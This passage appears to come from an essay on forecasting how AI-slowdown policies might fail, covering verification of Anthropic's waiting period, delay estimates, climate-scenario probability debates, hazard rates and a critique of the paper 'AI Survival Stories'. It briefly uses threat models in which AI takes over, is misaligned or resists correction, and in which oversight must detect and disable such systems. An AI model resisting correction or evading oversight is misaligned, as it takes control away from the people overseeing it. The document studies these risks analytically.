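*Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei calls the wait an experiment that may grow longer. That description is honest, but it makes failure harder to define. If Anthropic dropped the wait next year, it could say the experiment was over, and critics could say it had broken its word. An end date or a minimum number of models would make clear which was right.

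### The parts that outsiders can't see

Outsiders can read the law, but they can't see which model a company's researchers are using. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even auditors couldn't confirm a delay in internal use without verified records of how the company uses its computing power, because the company could run the banned research on machines that nobody monitors.

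In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) consider the basic form of such records too easy to cheat, but they estimate that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. Amodei's outline would also place outside evaluators inside the companies with roughly an employee's access, which would make them much more likely than a journalist to notice a breach.

Until such checks exist, the lack of a reported breach is weak evidence of compliance. Poudyal scores silence in the documents as an open question rather than as permission, and a forecaster should treat silence from the companies the same way. A forecaster should record a success only if an auditor confirms compliance. If nobody has the access to do that, the forecast should resolve as "unverified", because declaring success by default would reward companies for hiding their research.

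The law also has to say who decides whether a model is significantly more capable and whether a particular use is banned. Amodei says AI companies have used models for years for routine jobs such as writing code to filter data. He wants to draw a line somewhere between those jobs and AI that builds its own successor. If the law names an agency but gives it no test to apply, it will have the weakness Poudyal found in 50 of 75 cases. Companies could then obey the law as they understood it while their new models did most of the research.

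### How much delay would be enough

The policy's effect is the hardest part to judge. Lifland's modelling suggests that a wait of 60 to 90 days, applied to every improvement from January 2027, would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months, and that Anthropic's 14-day wait would delay it by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both analyses use the AI Futures Project's model, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation.

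The total delay is longer than a single wait because each new generation of models has to wait. But the waits don't simply add up. Häggström supposes that six more generations would follow once AI starts improving itself. If research stopped completely during each 14-day wait, they would add

6 × 14 = 84 days.

Gould and Bostock's figure is less than half of that because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

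Whether such a delay is a success depends on the aim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wanted to slow progress so that risk prevention "has time to keep up", and Gould and Bostock quote his hope that pacing might gain "an extra year or two". A 60-day wait would fail by that standard even with perfect compliance, since 126 days is about a third of a year. But the wait is one of five proposals, so it would be unfair to expect it to deliver the whole year. A wait that performs as Lifland expects would pass the three-month threshold.

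Whether Anthropic's other delay counts as a failure can depend on which aim it is judged by. The company has postponed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. In Lifland's model, this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks that estimate is slightly too low. The postponement hardly works as a way to slow AI down. But Anthropic's stated purpose was to protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and the number of days doesn't measure whether it did that.

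The law's start date also matters. Suppose it takes effect on 31 December 2027. If ronbodkin's later date for AI that outperforms top experts is right, the law will have more than a year to slow that AI's arrival. If the June 2027 date is right, the AI will already have existed for about six months, so the law can't delay it. The forecaster should then drop the three-month test and record that Congress adopted the policy on time but the AI arrived before the law took effect.

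## How to give failure branches probabilities

Once forecasters have defined each kind of failure, they can estimate how likely each one is. Experts on climate scenarios have argued about whether to do this since 2000, when the IPCC published its 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities.

### The dispute over climate scenarios

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider wanted experts to assign probabilities to the scenarios. According to the IPCC (2007), his side argues that if experts don't, decision-makers will, without the techniques that experts use to control well-known biases. Two developers of the scenarios, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), disagreed in *Nature*. In *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate*, they wanted researchers to study all the potential outcomes rather than guess which was most likely. According to the IPCC's summary, their side thinks that experts know too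 little about how the parts of the problem interact, so the probabilities they give may misrepresent the uncertainty.

Users soon did what Schneider had predicted. In 2001 the climate researchers Wigley and Raper treated the scenarios as equally likely. Srikrishnan, Guan and colleagues (2021) call this problematic in *Highest CO2 Emissions Scenarios Are Extreme Given Observations and Expert Judgements*. They tried to supply better probabilities with a simple model of the world economy, fitted to more than a century of data and two expert surveys. They produced four distributions, each with different assumptions about how much fossil fuel remains or how fast clean technology spreads. They estimated a less than 1% chance that emissions up to 2100 would exceed those in SSP5-8.5, the old worst case.

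That figure assumes that governments add no policies to those already in force. It also comes from a model in which coal can't regain a larger share of energy use, so it doesn't include the chance of a policy rollback. The rest of the distribution now looks too high. Srikrishnan and colleagues put median emissions for 2018 to 2100 at about 1,200 billion tonnes of carbon, or 4,400 billion tonnes of CO2. Subtracting six years of emissions at about 40 billion tonnes a year leaves roughly 4,200 billion from 2024. The new High scenario, which its designers meant to be as high as plausible, has 3,820 billion. Within five years, another group had set an upper limit below this careful median, which supports Grubler and Nakicenovic's doubts.

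### Looking for policies that do tolerably in many futures

Researchers at RAND proposed a way to plan without agreeing on probabilities first. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, call uncertainty "deep" when analysts don't know, or the parties can't agree on, how the world works, how likely the inputs are or how to value the results. Their method has four elements:

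- A computer generates hundreds to millions of scenarios.
- The planner looks for a robust strategy, one that does reasonably well in most of them compared with the alternatives, and not for the best strategy in a single expected future.
- The strategy can adapt as new information arrives.
- People propose strategies, and the computer searches for futures in which they do badly.

They tried the method on global sustainable development. No fixed strategy proved robust, so they turned to strategies that change with events.

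In *Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers*, Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues (2004) first find a robust strategy and only then consider probabilities, asking how likely severe climate damage would have to be to justify abandoning it. People can agree that the chance is below that threshold without agreeing on the chance itself. They don't claim that this method removes subjective judgement, since somebody still chooses the models and strategies to compare.

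According to the same paper, starting with probabilities works better when science can define the limits of a problem, or when there are few ways to hedge. The RAND approach suits problems that may bring surprises and offer many ways to hedge. Starting with probabilities mostly suits failure branches for one named policy, because there are few branches and each has a date and a written test. Grubler and Nakicenovic's objection is much stronger for a whole imagined world, such as the British government's Take-Off scenario. Schneider's argument is strongest when users need a number to set a budget or design a sea wall.

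### Adding up the branches

If exactly one branch can happen, the overall forecast is

P(outcome) = sum over all branches of P(branch) × P(outcome | branch),

where the vertical bar means "given". Forecasters of AI risk already use sums of this kind. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) puts the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

Here p₁ is the chance that transformative AI arrives, p₂ the chance that it then takes over, p₃ the chance that it is misaligned, and p₄ the chance that it resists correction if it is aligned. If all four were 50%, disaster would have a 12.5% probability through misaligned AI and 6.25% through aligned AI that resists correction, or about 19% in total. None of the four stages is a policy, so a failed law would affect the result only by changing one of these probabilities.

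This example uses illustrative numbers and gives the policy its own branches. Governments are considering an agreement to slow down AI starting in 2027, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that a named dangerous capability arrives by 2035. Governments have a 30% chance of adopting the agreement. If they adopt it, there is a 70% chance that countries obey it, and if they do, an 80% chance that it is effective. An effective agreement has a 5% chance of failing each year, so its chance of surviving all eight years is 0.95^8 ≈ 0.66.

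| Branch | Calculation | Weight | Chance of the capability by 2035 | Weight × chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not adopted | 1 − 0.3 | 70% | 80% | 56.0% |
| Evaded | 0.3 × 0.3 | 9% | 75% | 6.8% |
| Obeyed but ineffective | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 4.2% | 70% | 2.9% |
| Collapsed | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.34 | 5.7% | 60% | 3.4% |
| Successful | 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.66 | 11.1% | 20% | 2.2% |
| **Total** | | **100%** | | **71%** |

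A reader who saw only the policy-success scenario would put the chance of the capability at 20%, but the full forecast is about 71%. Even if governments were certain to adopt the agreement, the chance would be 51%, because the agreement could fail later. A fuller version would add branches for late adoption and weakening, the other two of the six kinds of failure.

The next table changes two of the inputs.

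| | Hazard rate 5% | Hazard rate 15% |
|---|---|---|
| **30% chance of adoption** | 71% | 74% |
| **60% chance of adoption** | 63% | 68% |

Tripling the hazard rate from 5% to 15% adds only 3 percentage points to the chance of the capability when adoption is unlikely, because few futures then contain an agreement that could collapse. Given adoption, it adds 9 points, raising the chance from 51% to 60%. A forecaster in 2026 should therefore spend most of the effort on estimating whether governments will adopt the agreement, while the diplomats drafting it should worry about how long it will last.

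Some decisions don't need exact weights. Suppose a health ministry can spend £10 million on preparations that would save it £40 million if the capability arrives. Preparing is worthwhile if the chance of arrival exceeds 25%. That chance is 20% on the success branch and at least 60% on every other branch, so the ministry should prepare unless it gives the success branch a weight of more than 87.5%. Officials who disagree about whether the weight is 11% or 40% can still agree to prepare. This example applies the RAND researchers' threshold question to policy failure.

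### Hazard rates

An agreement with a hazard rate of *h* has a (1 − *h*)^*T* chance of lasting *T* years. At 5% a year, that is 77% after five years and 60% after ten.

A hazard rate also shows when collapses are likely to happen. In the example, about 55% of the collapses within eight years come in the first four, which a single "collapsed" branch doesn't show. If a late collapse would be more dangerous than an early one, as it might be for the slowdown in *AI 2040*, the forecaster can use a separate branch for collapse in each year.

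The rate can change over time, as in Lifland's estimates for that slowdown, which imply a yearly rate of decline of roughly 8% to 10% in the first five years and 4% to 5% in the next five. At these rates, an agreement would have a 54% to 56% chance of avoiding decline over eight years. The constant rate that matches the ten-year estimate, 6.7%, gives 57%. A constant rate is therefore good enough for estimating the total chance of decline over the eight years, though it puts too few failures in the early years.

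Uncertainty about the rate itself has a larger effect over long periods. Suppose that an agreement is equally likely to be permanent or to have a hazard rate of 10%. The average rate is 5%, but its chance of surviving 30 years is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9^30 ≈ 52%,

compared with 21% at a known rate of 5%. The fragile agreements collapse early, so those that last are mostly the durable ones. A forecaster who is unsure of the rate should average the chances of survival and not the rates.

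### Where the weights come from

A forecaster can estimate a base rate for policy failure as a hazard rate, dividing the number of collapses by policy-years, the total time that comparable policies were in force. If researchers follow ten laws for four years each and two collapse, the rate is roughly two in 40 policy-years, or 5% a year. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6% to 18% a year, so the chance of surviving eight years could be anywhere between 20% and 95%. There is about this little data on AI policies, so their base rates are only a starting point.

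**Expert judgement.** Experts can allow for unusual circumstances, such as a minister's promise to resign if the policy fails, but they tend to be overconfident. Lempert and colleagues describe an estimate of how strongly the climate responds to greenhouse gases, based on temperatures since 1856, that was much wider than the IPCC's range. They also warn that decision-makers find probabilities most credible when these fit their own values and priorities. Both problems are probably worse for AI agreements, because many of the people who know a proposal best have campaigned for or against it. Separate questions about adoption, compliance and survival at least show where they disagree.

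**Markets.** A contract that pays $1 if governments adopt the agreement should trade at about 30 cents if traders share the forecaster's view. A second contract could pay $1 if they adopt it and the capability also arrives by 2035. In the example it would be worth 15.3 cents, and dividing one price by the other gives the conditional forecast:

15.3 / 30 = 51%.

This method becomes unreliable for unlikely branches. A contract on success is worth 11.1 cents, and a contract on both success and the capability is worth 2.2 cents. If the second price is a cent too high, the implied chance of the capability given success rises from 20% to 29%. Traders also have little reason to correct such an error when they would have to wait until 2035 for their money.

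### Linked stages and long chains

The worked example can multiply the probabilities of its stages even if the stages aren't independent, because its 70% is the chance that countries obey an agreement *given that they have adopted it*. A forecaster who uses a general figure for compliance instead can get a badly wrong estimate.

Suppose that governments are equally likely to be alarmed about AI or calm. Alarmed governments have a 50% chance of adopting an agreement and would obey it 90% of the time. For calm governments, the figures are 10% and 30%. Overall, adoption has a 30% chance and average compliance is 60%, which seems to give

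0.3 × 0.6 = 18%

for an agreement that governments adopt and obey. The correct figure is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 24%,

because most of the governments that adopt it are alarmed ones.

This kind of link raises the chance of success when every stage has to work, but among backups it raises the chance that they all fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) notes that if the failures of several safety techniques are perfectly correlated, using them together provides "no additional protection at all". Ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail once in ten billion cases if they were independent, but once in ten if they always failed together. The paper therefore recommends that research often favour techniques that fail for different reasons, even if each is less reliable. If one safeguard fails 10% of the time, adding another that fails 20% of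 the time for unrelated reasons would cut the risk of both failing to 2%, while adding a copy of the first would leave it at 10%.

Listing more stages can also make any policy look hopeless. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists eight conditions on which Google's April 2025 safety plan depends, and warns that all eight are much less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had an 80% chance and they were independent, the chance of all eight holding would be about 17%. The warning is fair, but splitting a stage into smaller steps shouldn't change its overall probability. If a stage with a 70% chance is split into two equally likely steps, each should get about 84%, so that their product is still 70%. Giving each step 70% would lower the stage's chance to 49% without any new evidence.

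A list of conditions can also leave out alternatives. The same post notes that one of Google's conditions can be met in several ways. If a condition can be met in three independent ways, each with a 50% chance, it has an 87.5% chance of being met. Someone who had split the path to the 1987 Montreal Protocol into eight steps and given each a 70% chance would have put the treaty's chances at about 6%. A forecaster who gets a very low product should look for missing links and alternatives before believing it.

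### A forecast given adoption is not the effect of adoption

In the worked example, the chance of the capability is 80% if governments don't adopt the agreement and 51% if they do. This 29-point difference is the effect of adoption only if the futures with an agreement are otherwise like those without one.

Suppose instead that the agreement has no effect at all. AI progress is equally likely to be slow or fast. The capability has a 50% chance of arriving by 2035 if progress is slow and 90% if it is fast. Governments have a 50% chance of adopting the agreement if progress is slow, but only 10% if it is fast, because they run out of time. The conditional forecasts are then

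- Given adoption: (0.25 × 50% + 0.05 × 90%) / 0.30 ≈ 57%
- Given no adoption: (0.25 × 50% + 0.45 × 90%) / 0.70 ≈ 76%

The agreement appears to lower the risk by 19 points, although it has no effect. If fast progress frightened governments into acting, the error would be in the opposite direction, and a useful agreement might appear to raise the risk.

A panel can reduce this problem by answering separately for slow and fast progress. In the example, the panel would then find no difference between adoption and rejection in either case. It can also imagine a vote so close that chance decides it, such as one legislator missing a train, since the futures in which the policy passes and fails should then be nearly the same apart from the policy and its effects. Neither method is perfect, but both estimate a policy's effect better than asking what would happen "if it passes".

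### Forecasts that change the policy they predict

A published forecast can affect what governments do. If a well-known panel gives a bill a 10% chance of passing, its sponsor may decide to work on something else, which helps make the forecast come true. Legislators can also respond to a frightening forecast by preventing what it predicts.

Suppose that the chance of a disaster would be 60% if nobody published a forecast, and that it falls by half a point for every point in the published figure. If the panel publishes *x*, the true chance is 0.6 − 0.5*x*. Publishing 60% lowers the true chance to 30%, so the forecast will look alarmist. The only figure that is still right after publication solves

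*x* = 0.6 − 0.5*x*,

which gives 40%. Few forecasters could estimate the size of such a reaction. A more practical answer is to state what the forecast assumes about it, for example that legislators do no more than they had already planned.

This problem is serious only if the forecast influences its readers and the readers influence the outcome. A forecast for ministers negotiating an AI agreement probably meets both conditions.

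### "AI survival stories" as a weighted set

In a philosophical paper, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, estimate the chance that AI destroys humanity by asking how it might not. They describe four survival stories:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
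- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI has goals that prevent it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** people can reliably detect and disable AI systems that want to.

Humanity survives if any one of these works. The chance of destruction is therefore the chance that the first fails, times the chance that the second fails given that the first has, and so on. The paper compares this to tossing up to four weighted coins, where one head means survival. "Destruction" includes near-extinction and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices, over a few thousand years.

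The paper works out the result for several imaginary forecasters. Each percentage is the chance that a story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed.

| Forecaster | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
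| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is at least 5% on fairly conservative assumptions. Even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined 80% chance can keep the total risk below 5% only by giving alignment or oversight more than a 75% chance of saving humanity.

The paper also stresses that multiplication magnifies disagreement. The optimist rates each story as nine times more likely to succeed than the pessimist does, and the paper says that the optimist's overall chance of survival is 6,561 times higher. That number is actually the ratio of their chances of destruction. The optimist's chance of survival is 99.99% and the pessimist's is 34%, so the optimist's is about three times as high. For a forecaster who gives each story between a 5% and 25% chance of success, the paper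 reports a 24% to 81% risk of destruction. The lower figure should be 32%, since 0.75^4 ≈ 0.32. Neither error changes the conclusion, but they show how easily people make mistakes when multiplying probabilities across several stages.

The ban is the only one of the four stories that is explicitly a policy, and its single percentage has to cover adoption, compliance and survival for thousands of years. Suppose that governments were certain to adopt a ban and everybody obeyed it. To have a 30% chance of lasting even 1,000 years, as the cultural plateau fan's figure would require, it would need a hazard rate of about

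1 − 0.3^(1/1000) ≈ 0.12% a year.

That is about a fortieth of the rate in the worked example. The paper recognises the difficulty and says that a ban would have to be an equilibrium, a situation that the parties have no reason to leave. But the model assigns the same chance of alignment to every failed ban, whether nobody adopts it or it collapses after fifty years. Fifty years of research, or of accumulating chips, could change that chance a great deal.

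Making one story more likely can also make another less likely. Cappelen and colleagues note that preventing an AI accident may remove the shock that would have led to a ban. They suggest that people who put their hopes in a ban should prepare to use accidents to bring about a ban. A safety technique could then make alignment or oversight more likely to succeed and a ban less likely, so a forecaster can't change one percentage without reconsidering the others.

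Critics have challenged both the model and its inputs. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, discusses the limits of such "linear" models and distinguishes risk from uncertainty. He also argues that a person with no reason to favour any outcome should give destruction a higher probability than first seems right, because of how the layers relate. The result depends heavily on the starting point. Giving each of the four stories a 50% chance yields a 6.25% risk of destruction. Spreading belief evenly over five outcomes, the four stories and destruction, yields 20%, more than three times as much, although both methods look like neutral ways to express ignorance.

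In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) objects that the paper doesn't substantiate its claim that extremely powerful AI would enter into destructive conflict with humanity. If he is right, alignment should get a higher probability. Raising it from 50% to 90% would cut the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 1.25%. In their response, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne return to three of their challenges to alignment, including the claim that AI systems will form goals that conflict with human goals. The formula can't settle this disagreement about inputs, but it shows that the disagreement can change the estimated risk fivefold.

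The paper also assumes that its four stories cover every way to survive, but says that readers could add others. A fifth story with a 20% chance of success would lower the moderate optimist's risk estimate to 5%. Leaving out a way to survive therefore makes the estimated risk too high.

### Scoring branches that never happen

A common way to score a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and what happened, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better. If governments reject the agreement in the worked example and the capability arrives in 2033, the 30% for adoption scores 0.3² = 0.09, and the 80% for the capability without an agreement scores 0.2² = 0.04. The overall forecast of 71% scores 0.29² ≈ 0.08. The forecasts for the other four branches, including the 20% on the success branch, can never be scored because those branches didn't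 happen.

This weakens the incentive to be honest. People who want governments to adopt a plan can promise excellent results, knowing that it probably won't pass and that they risk their reputation only if it does.

Several checks are still possible:

- **Consistency.** A panel can estimate the overall chance directly, before it sees the sum. If it says 50% while its branches add up to 71%, at least one number is wrong. In the worked example even certain adoption would only bring the total down to 51%, so the panel would have to revise more than its odds of adoption.
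- **Many policies.** A group that gives 40 policies a hazard rate of 5% should see about two of them collapse in the next year. If eight do, its rates are probably too low.
- **Conditions that are met.** A forecaster who makes 100 conditional forecasts may see 30 of the conditions come true and can be scored on those. But governments adopt easy policies more often than hard ones, so a good record on reporting rules says little about treaties.
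- **Trials of one stage.** Two countries could let each other inspect a few data centres before signing anything. The result would test part of the compliance estimate, even if they never adopted the agreement.

None of these checks measures a policy's effect, even when governments adopt the policy. Suppose they sign the agreement, it holds, and the capability has not arrived by 2035. That outcome would favor a forecaster who had given the capability a 20% chance on that branch over one who had given it 80%, by odds of four to one. But the second forecaster might have been right about the agreement's effect and unlucky with the outcome, and nobody can rerun those eight years without the agreement to see whether the capability would have arrived.
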